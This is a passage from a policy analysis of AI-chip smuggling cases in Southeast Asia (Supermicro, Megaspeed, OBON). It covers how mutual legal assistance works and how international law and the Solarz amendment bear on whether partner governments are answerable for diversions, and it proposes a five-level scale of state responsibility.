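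Messages are the best evidence of intent. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say they have encrypted chats about how many servers Company-1 should order, where in China they should go and how to hide this from the compliance team. Chats also provide most of the evidence in another American case, in which the planned diversion never happened. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring* announced charges in March 2026 against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English over planned shipments through Thailand. Gerut reports from the court records that English ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, about 600 of them with restricted chips, supposedly for Thai customers. A company's compliance checks stopped the order, and a later one for 500 servers also failed. When Kelly drafted a sales pitch that mentioned China,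 Zheng allegedly told Kelly to delete the references, adding that "no one can hold it as evidence against us". As of May 2026, prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges.

Investigators usually get messages by seizing a phone or persuading someone to cooperate, which is easiest with people within reach of American courts. The record is therefore most complete for the Americans and Taiwanese who arranged the deals and least complete for the buyers in China. In the Khan case, a customer, Libya, supplied the missing evidence. Chinese buyers have little reason to do the same, though evidence occasionally emerges from the Chinese side. The Star mentions that the Chinese parent of one official Nvidia partner told the authorities in Beijing that it had bought Supermicro servers containing banned chips.

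### What the partner government knew

Nearly all this evidence shows what private people and companies told suppliers, inspectors and each other. Officials in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand barely appear in it. Such evidence can be strong enough to send a broker to prison without showing whether a ministry knew about the diversion.

In the Thai case, Bloomberg's sources identify Company-1 as OBON, which helped to create Siam AI, the company leading Thailand's effort to build a national AI cloud. Siam AI's chief executive, Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, ran OBON until at least May 2024 and is a nephew of Thaksin Shinawatra, a former prime minister. Ratanaphon says that he left OBON when he started Siam AI, and that Siam AI had no part in any smuggling. If Bloomberg's sources are right, these connections are a reason to question Thai officials, who may have known the people involved, but they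 aren't evidence that any official knew where the servers went.

A better argument starts from what the Thai state could see. OBON had announced a small data centre in Bangkok, and its imports of AI servers were large enough for swings in them to show up in a commercial trade database. A customs officer who compared the two might have wondered where the servers were. If OBON was Company-1, this supports a claim that Thailand *should* have known, and the claim is stronger from May 2026, when the press named the company. The available evidence doesn't show that Thailand did know.

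For Singapore, even the order of events is unclear. Shanmugam said the original tip did not come from a foreign government and that Singapore opened its own investigation. Tan traces the case to the American inquiry into DeepSeek, and American lawmakers had already singled out Singapore in a January 2025 letter, a month before the raids. Both accounts could be true, since a government under foreign suspicion has more reason to follow up an anonymous tip. The difference matters for judging whether Singapore acted willingly or because it felt under scrutiny.

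Proof that a partner government knew about the diversion would have to come from other records: a dated American warning that named a company, a reply from the ministry that received it, permits that officials issued afterwards, or messages between officials and the traders. The United States can create the warning itself by telling a partner what it has found and recording the date. Without such a record, it would be in roughly the same position as it was with Pakistan in 2009, with no evidence to counter the government's denial.

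## Asking the partner government to investigate

Washington can create such a record by asking the partner government, formally and in writing, for help with a case. The request can also advance the investigation itself, because American agents depend on the local authorities for searches and seizures.

The inquiries into Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose chips Nvidia's auditors had trouble finding, show how badly this step can go. By November 2026, American investigators had been looking into the company for about two years, and the Singaporean police for 21 months. Singapore complained that it had asked the United States for evidence and received little. Malaysia, where the servers went, said it had received no formal request from either country. No government had announced charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

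### How mutual legal assistance works

Police forces can help each other informally. A detective in Singapore can write to the FBI, and the FBI may share what it already knows. This is quick, but it depends on goodwill, and neither force can make a bank or company hand over records just because a foreign colleague asks. To compel anyone, investigators normally need mutual legal assistance, a formal procedure in which one state uses its legal powers to collect evidence for a criminal case in another.

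The request goes from one country's central office to the other's. In the United States that office is the Justice Department, and in Singapore and Malaysia it is the attorney-general. The receiving office checks the request against its country's law and passes it to police or prosecutors, who ask a local court for an order or a warrant if they need one. The evidence returns by the same route, certified so that a court in the requesting country will accept it.

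A treaty between the two countries usually sets the terms for such a request. The United States has general treaties of this kind with Malaysia and Thailand, but with Singapore it has long had only a narrower agreement on drug trafficking. But all four countries belong to the United Nations Convention against Transnational Organized Crime, which can take the place of a bilateral treaty when an organised group commits a serious crime across borders. Singapore's statute also lets it help countries with which it has no treaty, if they promise to do the same in return.

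Under the convention, the requesting authority must identify itself, describe the investigation, summarise the facts, and explain what evidence it wants and why. Where possible, it should also name the people concerned and say where they are. In a chip case the request has to be quite specific, because a foreign prosecutor told only "please investigate Megaspeed" would have nothing to put before a judge. A usable request would list the servers' serial numbers and sale dates, quote what the buyer declared about the end user, and explain why the declaration looks false. It would then ask for particular things, such as the export declarations for certain weeks, the lease on a data-centre hall, or a visit to read the serial numbers from the machines.

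The request must usually also describe conduct that is a crime in the receiving country, a condition known as dual criminality. Breaking an American export rule is not in itself a crime in Singapore. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) states that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but expects companies to take them into account and acts against those that evade them by fraud. An American request that alleged only an unlicensed shipment to China might therefore fail. If it alleged fraud on the seller, as the charges in the Aperia case do, it would describe an offence punishable in Singapore by up to 20 years in prison.

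The same facts will often support both versions. But if the trader told the supplier the truth and the supplier didn't mind, a fraud request would give Singapore little basis for helping, because the trader made no false representation. A request to Malaysia could rest on the July 2025 permit rule. For chips that left before then, it would need another ground, such as a false customs declaration.

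Mutual legal assistance also covers only criminal cases, whereas BIS's decisions to license or blacklist a company are administrative. Under the convention, a state that receives evidence for a trial may not use it for anything else without the sender's consent. If the United States might want to use a partner's evidence for both a prosecution and a BIS decision, it should say so in its request.

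### The inquiries into Megaspeed, 2024 to 2026

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement of 16 November 2026 that Commerce had opened the American inquiry in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion detected suspicious activity. In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service opened an investigation on their own initiative into suspected false declarations in server purchases, and it also covered Megaspeed. In May, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list.

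BIS agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed with Singaporean officers on 24 June 2025. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, this was when Singapore first learned of American interest in the company. If so, the United States investigated a Singaporean company for at least the first half of 2025 without telling Singapore, which was investigating the same company.

The governments describe that day differently. The American departments call the check an "enforcement action" and say that agents interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. The Singaporean ministry calls it a voluntary check at which Huang was present. It adds that Singapore's police interviewed her the same day for their own investigation and impounded her passport. The check could have been both voluntary and an enforcement action, since BIS could not have forced its way in. Neither government's statement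 includes the result of the check.

After the check, the Justice Department took the lead in the American criminal investigation. Little of this was public. On 13 October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton asked Commerce to investigate Megaspeed, according to swark.today's *Senator Cotton Requests Investigation into Megaspeed for Skirting U.S. Export Laws* (2025). Commerce had begun investigating at least nine months earlier.

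In February 2026 the Singaporean police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport on 26 February and barred her from coming back, and she left the same day. The United States had announced no charge against her during the eight months Singapore kept her in the country, and without one it could not seek her extradition. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

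Even so, Singapore helped American investigators more than Pakistan did in the Khan case, since it admitted BIS agents and kept the main witness's passport.

The case became a public scandal in November 2026 after reports that Huang had had an affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and that some American officials suspected her of ties to Chinese espionage, an allegation Beijing denies. *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says it began in 2024* (The Business Times, 2026) recounts these reports. Within about a week, all three governments issued statements explaining their actions. Most of the official chronology comes from these statements, which officials wrote while being criticized for doing too little.

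### The evidence Singapore asked for

Singapore's police needed foreign records from the start of their investigation. The servers had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia without entering the local market. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to what the buyers had declared. They couldn't settle that from declarations filed in Singapore, so they asked for information from the United States, where the supplier's records were, and from the countries the servers had reached.

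Supermicro was the most important American supplier, and the Ministry of Home Affairs says the company gave only limited cooperation. On 7 July 2025, the Singaporean police and officials from the attorney-general's office raised this with the American authorities and asked for help. The police have repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times since September 2025. Sixteen months after the first meeting, the ministry said Singapore had still received "limited information or assistance" about the company.

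No American agency has publicly answered the complaint. Garekar (2026) asked three agencies about it for *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. The State Department had nothing to add, the FBI did not reply, and the Justice Department pointed to its March 2026 announcement of the Supermicro charges. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, then discussed the case with the US deputy secretary of state in Washington, but they disclosed only a commitment to keep talking. The joint statement that followed on 16 November did not mention Singapore's requests.

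The Justice Department's reply may point to a reason. In the summer of 2025 the alleged scheme inside Supermicro was still going on, and pressing the company to open its files to a foreign police force could have warned the suspects. The UN convention lets a state postpone help that would interfere with its own investigation. This is only a guess at the American motive, and it explains less after the charges became public in March 2026. Even then, prosecutors preparing for trial may still want to hold evidence back. Under the convention, a state that postpones help is also expected to discuss whether it could give part of it, or give it on conditions, but Singapore's account includes no such discussion.

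Both countries may have lost a prosecution because of the delay. Supermicro's files could have shown what a buyer declared, in whose name and on whose instructions, which is roughly what the Singaporean police needed to prove. They had been asking the Americans for help for seven months when they dropped that part of the case against Huang. Nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the files would have implicated or cleared her.

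Singapore's version deserves some caution too. The ministry published it while facing questions about why it had let Huang leave, and a shortage of American evidence was a convenient answer. It also did not say whether Singapore had formally requested mutual legal assistance or had only asked at meetings and in letters. This matters because American prosecutors need a formal request before they can ask a federal court to order a company to produce records for a foreign criminal case. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong put the complaint more mildly on 24 November: "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming" (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

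### Malaysia and the missing request

Malaysia was the obvious place to look for the servers. Its government initially responded, on 10 November 2026, that it was not investigating Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm. Trade minister Johari Ghani explained that there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority" (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

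Three days later the trade ministry changed its tone, saying that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and was working with customs to find out whether any chips the companies had imported had since left the country, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but the ministry said the visits were routine monitoring and did not clear anyone. On the same day Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that he had seen no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia. He also said that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request, and that Malaysia would cooperate if they did.

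This is hard to reconcile with Singapore's statement a day earlier that it had sought information from the places the servers went. Perhaps the police forces had been in touch informally and Anwar was speaking only of formal requests. Singapore did not name the countries it had asked, so it may have meant others. Either way, if Anwar was right, two governments had spent well over a year investigating whether servers had left Malaysia, and neither had made a formal request to Malaysia.

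The United States may have held back because a formal request tells officials in the partner country which company is under suspicion, and one of them might warn it. That is a good reason to wait at the start of an inquiry, but it became a poor one after 24 June 2025, when BIS agents met with Megaspeed's chief executive and the company learned of their interest directly.

Malaysia had little incentive to investigate on its own. Data centres made up 43.9 percent of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026, and people in the industry told Teoh that about half of the country's data-centre capacity serves Chinese customers. Malaysian rules don't require operators to disclose their end users. Until he receives a detailed request, a minister in that position can truthfully say that nobody has shown him any evidence.

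On 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries that it considered a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". That evening, Alhadjri and Zain (2026) reported in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* that Malaysia would conduct its own review of whether chips had left the country and whether the shipments had complied with Malaysian law. The timing suggests that the rule helped to prompt the review, or at least the announcement of it, though the ministry had already said on 13 November that it was checking with customs.

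### Seven companies on the Entity List

On 23 November Commerce moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, which means they need a licence for any item under American export rules and will probably not get one. The rule places Megaspeed International, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore; Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia; and Megaspeed (Thailand) in Thailand (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026).

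Malaysia's trade ministry accepts only Speedmatrix and MSFusion as Malaysian entries, according to The Star's *Two Malaysian entities added to US BIS entity list* (2026). "PT" is the usual abbreviation for a limited company in Indonesia, which may explain why the two governments disagree about the country of registration. The disagreement matters because a request for records has to go to the country where a company is registered.

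Commerce cited a "significant risk" that the companies were, or would become, involved in diverting advanced chips. A committee of officials from several departments made this judgment about risk, which is not a finding that any of the seven diverted anything. The rule does not identify any chips that reached a forbidden user or any site that they left. Some press reports went further. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), a Reuters story, describes Megaspeed as "alleged by US authorities to have diverted advanced AI chips to China".

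The companies that have commented deny wrongdoing. About a week before the listing, Megaspeed said its business was lawful and complied with American export controls. It has also said that Huang left in August 2025, and it has opened an internal investigation. Press reports identify Apex as a subsidiary of Alibaba, though the rule names no parent company for it. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will pursue every legal avenue to defend its reputation.

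The listing worked faster than two years of inquiries. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that within a day, Malaysia had advised data-centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. But the listing came 17 months after the check in Singapore, and it may make the remaining question harder to answer. If operators end their leases before anyone has counted the servers, the machines will have to move, and some could go missing with each move. The listing also doesn't help Singapore's prosecutors much, because an official statement that a company poses a risk can't prove in court that someone made a false declaration.

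Singapore is now looking for an arrangement that would spare it from enforcing American rules. The prime minister said on 24 November that the two governments were working on information sharing and on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". He gave no details, but the mechanism might be standing permission for checks like the one in June 2025.

More checks in Singapore would do little for a case like Megaspeed's if the servers are in Malaysia. In the spring of 2025, Commerce was already asking Nvidia for its sales records. With serial numbers from Nvidia and the server makers, it could have asked Malaysia to inspect Speedmatrix's halls the same day BIS visited Megaspeed in Singapore, before the company had time to prepare. The inspection would have shown which machines were there. The Malaysian government would also have had a dated, specific request nearly a year and a half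 before its trade minister said nobody had formally asked.

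## Deciding how far the partner state is answerable

If a partner government ignores a request of this kind, Washington has to decide how far that government shares responsibility for a trader's sales. International law has long dealt with this question, and Congress gave its own answer in a 1985 statute. For AI chips, the international rules mostly favour the partner, because they seldom treat a private sale as an act of the state and no treaty obliges a partner to enforce American export controls. The United States therefore has to judge its partners by its own standard, though it can borrow much of that standard from existing law.

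### When a private act counts as the state's own

The usual starting point is the set of articles on state responsibility completed by the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary law, which binds states through general practice. Under article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Attribution means legally treating a person's or company's act as the act of a state, and whether that act was lawful is a separate question.

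A sale by a Malaysian company is not Malaysia's act just because the company is Malaysian. The acts of state organs do count as acts of the state, and those organs include every ministry, court and customs post, whatever its rank. So do the acts of private bodies when they use governmental powers given to them by law, such as a company that runs a free zone and issues export clearances there. Under article 7, official acts count even when the official exceeds his authority or disobeys orders. If a customs officer takes a bribe to clear servers under a false description, the clearance is an act of the state, but the sale is still the trader's act. Khan ran a state laboratory, so Pakistan could not have avoided attribution merely by showing that nobody had authorised him.

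State-owned companies are harder to classify, and they matter because many governments own part of the firms that build their national data centres. Tribunals generally treat such a company as separate from its owner. The state is responsible for the company's acts if the company was using public powers, or if the government used its ownership to bring about the particular result. A state would therefore not be responsible merely because a telecoms company whose main shareholder is a ministry resold servers to a buyer in Shenzhen, but it would be if the ministry had told the board to make the sale.

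Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The leading case on control is Nicaragua's suit against the United States over the contras, rebels that Washington had financed and equipped. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras but not for the abuses they committed. Heavy funding and even general control did not show that Washington had directed those abuses. Nicaragua would have had to prove "effective control" of the operations in which they took place.

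In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. The test required only "overall control" of an armed force, which meant helping to plan and supervise its operations as well as paying for it. The ICJ rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007, when Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide. The court found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica, but that Serbia did not order the massacre or have effective control of the operation. It still held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide, because Serbia had influence over those forces, knew there was a serious risk and did nothing.

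These judgments make it hard to attribute a chip diversion to a state. A tax break, cheap electricity or a public stake in a data centre resembles the funding in the Nicaragua case, and would not make a later diversion the state's act. The United States would need to show an instruction about the shipment itself, such as a message from an official telling the company to send those servers to China. The public evidence in the chip cases includes no such instruction.

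A government can also take on responsibility afterwards, by acknowledging and adopting the conduct as its own (article 11). In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the occupation and announced that it would continue, and the ICJ held that this made the occupation an act of the Iranian state. In a chip case, a government might adopt the conduct if a minister declared that a company had sent servers to China as part of national policy and ordered customs to let the remaining servers through. Praise alone would probably not be enough. A pardon like the one Musharraf gave Khan isn't adoption either, since it treats the conduct as an offence.

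### Due diligence and the missing obligation

Serbia was responsible for failing to prevent the massacre, even though the massacre was not legally its own act. More generally, the duty of due diligence requires a state to take reasonable steps against harmful acts by private parties on its territory.

In the classic case, Corfu Channel, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters on 22 October 1946, and 45 sailors and officers died. In 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five, without finding out who had laid the mines. IILJ's *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016), from a law institute at New York University, explains that the court rejected Britain's claim that Albania had colluded with Yugoslavia, because so grave a charge needed more certainty than the evidence gave. But the court allowed Britain to prove by inference that Albania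 knew about the mines, because a state has exclusive control of its territory and its victims may be unable to get direct proof. Since Albania knew, it had a duty to warn the ships, under the principle that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

The International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* summarises the facts behind the inference. Albania had been guarding these waters closely and had fired towards British ships. After the explosions, it protested about the British navy but not about the minelaying, and it opened no judicial investigation. The minelayers needed at least two hours near the shore, laying the closest mine 500 metres from land, and coastguards keeping a normal lookout would have noticed them.

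Judge Bohdan Winiarski disagreed about what this proved. In *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Winiarski* (1949), he argued that a normal lookout would have seen the minelayers, but that Albania's was far from normal. The commander of the coastal defences was away, and the watch was even thinner at night. Winiarski still thought Albania might be responsible on another ground, because it had neglected to keep a proper watch and had made no effort to find the culprits afterwards.

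Winiarski's dissent isn't law, but it identifies a weakness in a test based only on knowledge. The majority could infer that Albania knew largely because Albania was watching so closely. It is harder to show that a government knew where AI servers went if it has never monitored them. Malaysia, which has required permits for American AI chips since July 2025, would therefore find it harder to plead ignorance than a neighbour with no such rule. A knowledge test thus rewards governments for not looking. Winiarski's test avoids this problem because it also considers what a government does after being told of a diversion.

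The ICJ explained in later judgments what diligence involves. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on their shared river, it held that a state must enforce its rules with some vigilance and monitor private operators as well as public ones. A permit requirement for chips would not satisfy that standard if nobody inspected the data halls. The duty also depends on what a state can do. In 2005 the court refused to find that Zaire had tolerated rebels who were attacking Uganda, because neither government had been able to stop the armed groups in that border region.

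Even a partner that carelessly lets chips through will usually have broken no international rule. The Corfu Channel principle protects the *rights* of other states, and the United States has no general right that a server sold in Kuala Lumpur stay there. Its export rules bind companies under American law and the buyer's promise binds the buyer, but neither creates an obligation for Malaysia. Under Article 13 of the International Law Commission's text, a state breaches an obligation only if that obligation binds it when the act occurs.

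Governments have argued about a similar problem in cyberspace, where hackers often work from countries that did not send them. According to *Due diligence*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, it is controversial whether the duty of due diligence binds states in cyberspace, and some, including Israel, have treated it as a voluntary norm. The African Union's position, reproduced by CCDCOE, is that due diligence operates "in the context of other primary rules", meaning rules on what states must or must not do. *Denmark's Position Paper* refers to significant harm to another state's "legally protected interests". The Government of Ireland goes furthest and regards due diligence as a primary rule itself, so breaching it is enough to make a state responsible. Even the Irish view would not help much in holding states answerable for diverted chips, because it still concerns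 acts contrary to another state's rights.

An American precedent that Winiarski quoted may offer a partial way round this. In *United States v. Arjona* (1887), the US Supreme Court held that a state must use due diligence to prevent crimes on its territory "against another nation or its people". The case was about forged Colombian banknotes, so the duty isn't limited to violence. An American lawyer could argue that lying to Supermicro or Dell to obtain servers is also a crime against Americans. This might support a duty to act against the fraud, but not one to keep chips out of China. The comparison with banknotes is also imperfect, because governments generally accept that other states may issue their own money, but many do not accept that Washington may decide who in Asia can own advanced chips.

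No treaty fills the gap. The closest thing to one is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, but it is not legally binding and its members make their own licensing decisions.

### Resolution 1540

States did create the missing obligation for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. On 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 under the part of the UN Charter that lets it bind every member. The resolution obliges states to pass and enforce laws against helping non-state actors obtain these weapons. States must also secure related materials and police their borders. They must control exports, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, check end users, and punish violations.

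Since then, a government that has no export law and lets centrifuge parts pass through its port has breached an obligation of its own. Another state need not show that the government knew about the shipment. The resolution requires "appropriate effective" controls without defining them, so a government can still dispute how good its controls must be, but it can no longer deny that it must have them.

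The resolution came too late for the Khan case, and Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even if Khan's sales were Pakistan's own acts, it is therefore hard to name an international obligation they breached. Washington might have been able to attribute the sales to Pakistan but not to establish a breach. In a typical chip case today, it would be unable to establish either attribution or breach.

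It would be a stretch to apply Resolution 1540 to ordinary data-centre servers. A lawyer could argue that AI chips are "related materials", which the resolution defines to include items on national control lists that could be used to design weapons of mass destruction. BIS justifies its chip controls partly by the help that AI could give to weapons designers. But the resolution is mainly about terrorists and other non-state actors, while China is a recognised nuclear power. China also has a veto in the Security Council, which makes a similar resolution on AI chips very unlikely as long as the controls are aimed at China.

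### The Solarz amendment and the Pervez case

Congress took a much simpler approach to attribution. In July 1984 customs agents in Houston arrested Nazir Ahmed Vaid, a Pakistani trying to smuggle out krytrons, fast switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. History News Network's *Declassified State Department Documents Disclose Internal U.S. Government Debate* recounts that a plea bargain let him off with deportation. The following year Congress passed an amendment by Representative Stephen Solarz of New York. It cut off aid to any country without recognised nuclear-weapon status that illegally exported, or tried to export, American goods that would contribute significantly to its ability to make a nuclear explosive. The cutoff applied only if the president determined that the goods were meant for that purpose.

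The amendment treated an export by a private person as the country's own if the person was its agent or otherwise acted on its behalf or in its interests. This is far broader than effective control, since a smuggler can act in a country's interests even if no official told him to.

The Solarz Amendment was tested in July 1987, when American agents arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani who had tried to buy beryllium and maraging steel, an extra-strong steel used in centrifuges. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) traces what followed through declassified documents. Within days, Norman Wulf of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reviewed the amendment's requirements in *Solarz Amendment Applicability to the Pakistani Procurement Case* (1987). He saw a good case that each had been met, including the requirement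 that Pervez had been working for his government.

State Department lawyers wanted to move more slowly, and to see the papers that Canadian police had seized and hear the undercover recordings first. They and the Justice Department also wanted to leave the president as much discretion as possible, which might include waiting until the criminal trial ended. They argued that presidential action could prejudice the trial. Solarz replied that Congress had meant the president to act on a preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not".

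The evidence was good compared with the evidence in the chip cases. Pervez's notebooks contained the words "my expert is procurement manager for nuclear plant". Inam ul-Haq, whose company was buying for Khan's network, told Pervez in a letter not to put personal interests above national ones. General Zia ul-Haq, Pakistan's ruler, denied any official connection, said the steel had twenty or more uses, and complained that Washington wanted to "get one Pakistani in order to hang the entire government".

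On 17 December a jury convicted Pervez on five of eight counts. Twelve days later, in *Pakistan—Pervez Case and Solarz Amendment*, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau judged that the procurement network could not exist without the Pakistani government's "approval, protection, and funding" (Abramowitz, 1987). The memo linked the steel to Khan's laboratory and the beryllium to Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission.

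Pakistan's aid hardly changed. In the White House's *Presidential Determination No. 88-5 of January 15, 1988* (1988), President Reagan both invoked the amendment and waived it. The amendment allowed a waiver in the interests of the "common defense and security", and Pakistan was the main channel for American help to the Afghan fighters opposing the Soviet Union. The White House also cited Pakistan's promise to tighten its procurement procedures.

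Two people had suggested something between a full cut-off and nothing. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the arms control agency, wanted Reagan to invoke the amendment but delay the waiver, to press Pakistan to stop its illegal buying and limit its uranium enrichment. Congressman James Leach proposed a partial cut in aid. He objected that the amendment put the administration in such a difficult position that a waiver was "virtually inevitable", and the outcome supports his view.

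The case also shows the danger of tying a finding about a state to a criminal verdict. Pervez later won the right to a new trial because of a Supreme Court ruling on entrapment. In 1990 he pleaded no contest to one count of illegally exporting beryllium and was released for time served. The State Department's chief lawyer insisted that this did not suggest innocence. But a government that had based its case against Pakistan entirely on the verdict would have had trouble defending it.

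Congress could not simply copy the amendment for AI chips. Pervez was buying for his own country's bomb, so it made sense to ask whose interests he served. In a chip diversion, the hardware goes to China and the partner state gains at most some trade. The phrase "in the interests of" would cover almost no partner if read narrowly, and nearly all of them if profitable trade were enough. A better test is what the partner's officials knew and what they did about it.

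### Why a partner might owe nothing, and why that may not matter

A partner government can fairly object that one country's export controls create no duty for another. Singapore takes this view, although it prosecutes traders who evade foreign controls by fraud. Britain and France, among America's closest allies, went further in 1982, when the Reagan administration barred foreign companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. They ordered companies on their territory to deliver anyway, and Reagan lifted the ban within months. The United States itself, through an office in BIS, forbids its companies to join foreign boycotts that it does not support, chiefly the Arab League's boycott of Israel.

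The objection is right about the law, but it applies only if the United States accuses the partner of breaking a rule, and the United States can stop selling chips without doing that. In the Nicaragua case, which also involved an American trade embargo, the ICJ said that a state need not keep trading for longer than it sees fit unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it to. A treaty did require it in that case, and the embargo violated it. Trade agreements may also limit American penalties today. Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful step retorsion. A countermeasure is a step that would normally be illegal, and a state may take one only in response to another state's wrongful act.

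The United States may therefore attach conditions to access. In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that Commerce will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider a range of consequences for them. The United States may make this a condition of future sales even if the partner has not breached international law. The condition would not justify illegal measures, such as breaking a treaty with the partner.

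Fairness also matters, because a partner that learns of a condition only when it loses access has had no chance to meet it. If the two governments write the condition into a binding agreement beforehand, the partner knows what Washington expects. The agreement also creates the missing obligation, because failing to police the chips would then breach it.

### A scale of responsibility

A state that chooses to "tolerate evasion," in BIS's phrase, should be distinguished from one that takes part in it and from one that is merely too weak to stop it. The legal cases and the Pervez affair suggest five levels of state responsibility, from highest to lowest.

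| Step | What the government did | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | Ordered, arranged or hid the diversion | Official instructions about particular shipments; permits that officials knew were based on false papers |
| Tolerating | Knew about the diversion and let it continue | A dated warning that named the company, followed by new permits, further clearances or a tip-off |
| Neglecting | Had the means to find out or act, but took no reasonable steps | Imports far larger than the declared data centre could use; unanswered requests; powers and staff that stood idle |
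| Lacking capacity | Was willing to act but did not have the means | No legal power to search; no trained inspectors; requests for help and acceptance of it |
| Cooperating | Used the powers it had | Searches, seizures and charges; prompt answers; new rules where old ones fell short |

The three middle steps are easy to confuse because in each one an outsider sees that chips left and nobody stopped them. A warning helps separate tolerating from neglecting because it establishes a date from which officials knew. An offer of help separates neglecting from lacking capacity. The UAE accepted American training in 2007, so it lacked capacity at first. By 2010, when its export law still had no implementing regulations, neglect had become a more plausible explanation.

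A placement should cover one case over one period, because governments change and their agencies don't all behave the same way. In the Megaspeed case, Singapore mostly belongs on the cooperating step, given the inquiry and the requests for records that the Ministry of Home Affairs describes. Malaysia is harder to place because its customs officers cooperated by seizing servers at the airport, but its government was slow to check on Speedmatrix. Without a public record of an American warning, there is no good basis for saying that Malaysia tolerated a diversion, or even that one took place.

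The scale measures a government's fault, not the risk that chips will be diverted. A government that is willing to stop diversion but has no inspectors may lose as many chips to it as a careless one, and the United States may have to restrict sales to both. But the United States would have no reason to punish the willing government.

The standard of proof should rise with the seriousness of the charge. Washington should have something close to the certainty the ICJ demanded for collusion before it accuses a government of directing a diversion. It can reasonably infer that a government tolerated a diversion from a series of facts, as the court inferred Albania's knowledge. The civil standard Solarz had in mind seems sufficient for a decision about future licences.

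Suppose a cloud company in a partner state imports 1,000 AI servers in January and promises to keep them in a hall in the capital. The state pension fund owns a third of the company. In March BIS writes to the trade ministry with the serial numbers of 200 servers it believes are in China, and asks for an inspection within thirty days.

So far there is little to hold against the government. The pension fund's stake doesn't make the company's acts attributable to the state. If the hall has power for only 300 servers, an alert official might have wondered about the other 700, but this is weak evidence of neglect if nobody had the job of comparing the power supply with the number of servers.

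The thirty days pass without an inspection, and the ministry explains that it has no legal power to enter the hall. BIS offers to send two engineers if the ministry can persuade the company to admit them. If the ministry accepted, it would belong on the "lacking capacity" step. It is instead neglectful, because it doesn't reply even though it could have arranged the visit with a telephone call.

In June customs officers clear another 150 of the company's servers for Hong Kong as "computer parts", although the ministry had passed them the March letter. That clearance alone could be a mistake, but in July the ministry renews the company's import permit without asking about the missing machines. Together, the warning, the clearance and the renewal support a finding that the government is tolerating the diversion.

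In August investigators find a message in which a deputy minister told the company to move its servers before any inspectors arrived. If the deputy was using his official position, the instruction is an act of the state, even if he was taking bribes and defying his minister. The policy judgment should depend on what the government does next. If it arrests the deputy and opens the hall to inspectors, it has begun to cooperate, though its earlier conduct still counts against it. If it protects him and keeps investigators away, Washington has good reason to suspect he was not acting alone, but it would need evidence about his superiors before accusing the whole government of directing the diversion.

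Even then, the partner might not have broken any international obligation. But if it had signed a binding agreement in January to inspect the hall on request, failing to do so in April would already have been a breach.

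## Penalties on firms and individuals

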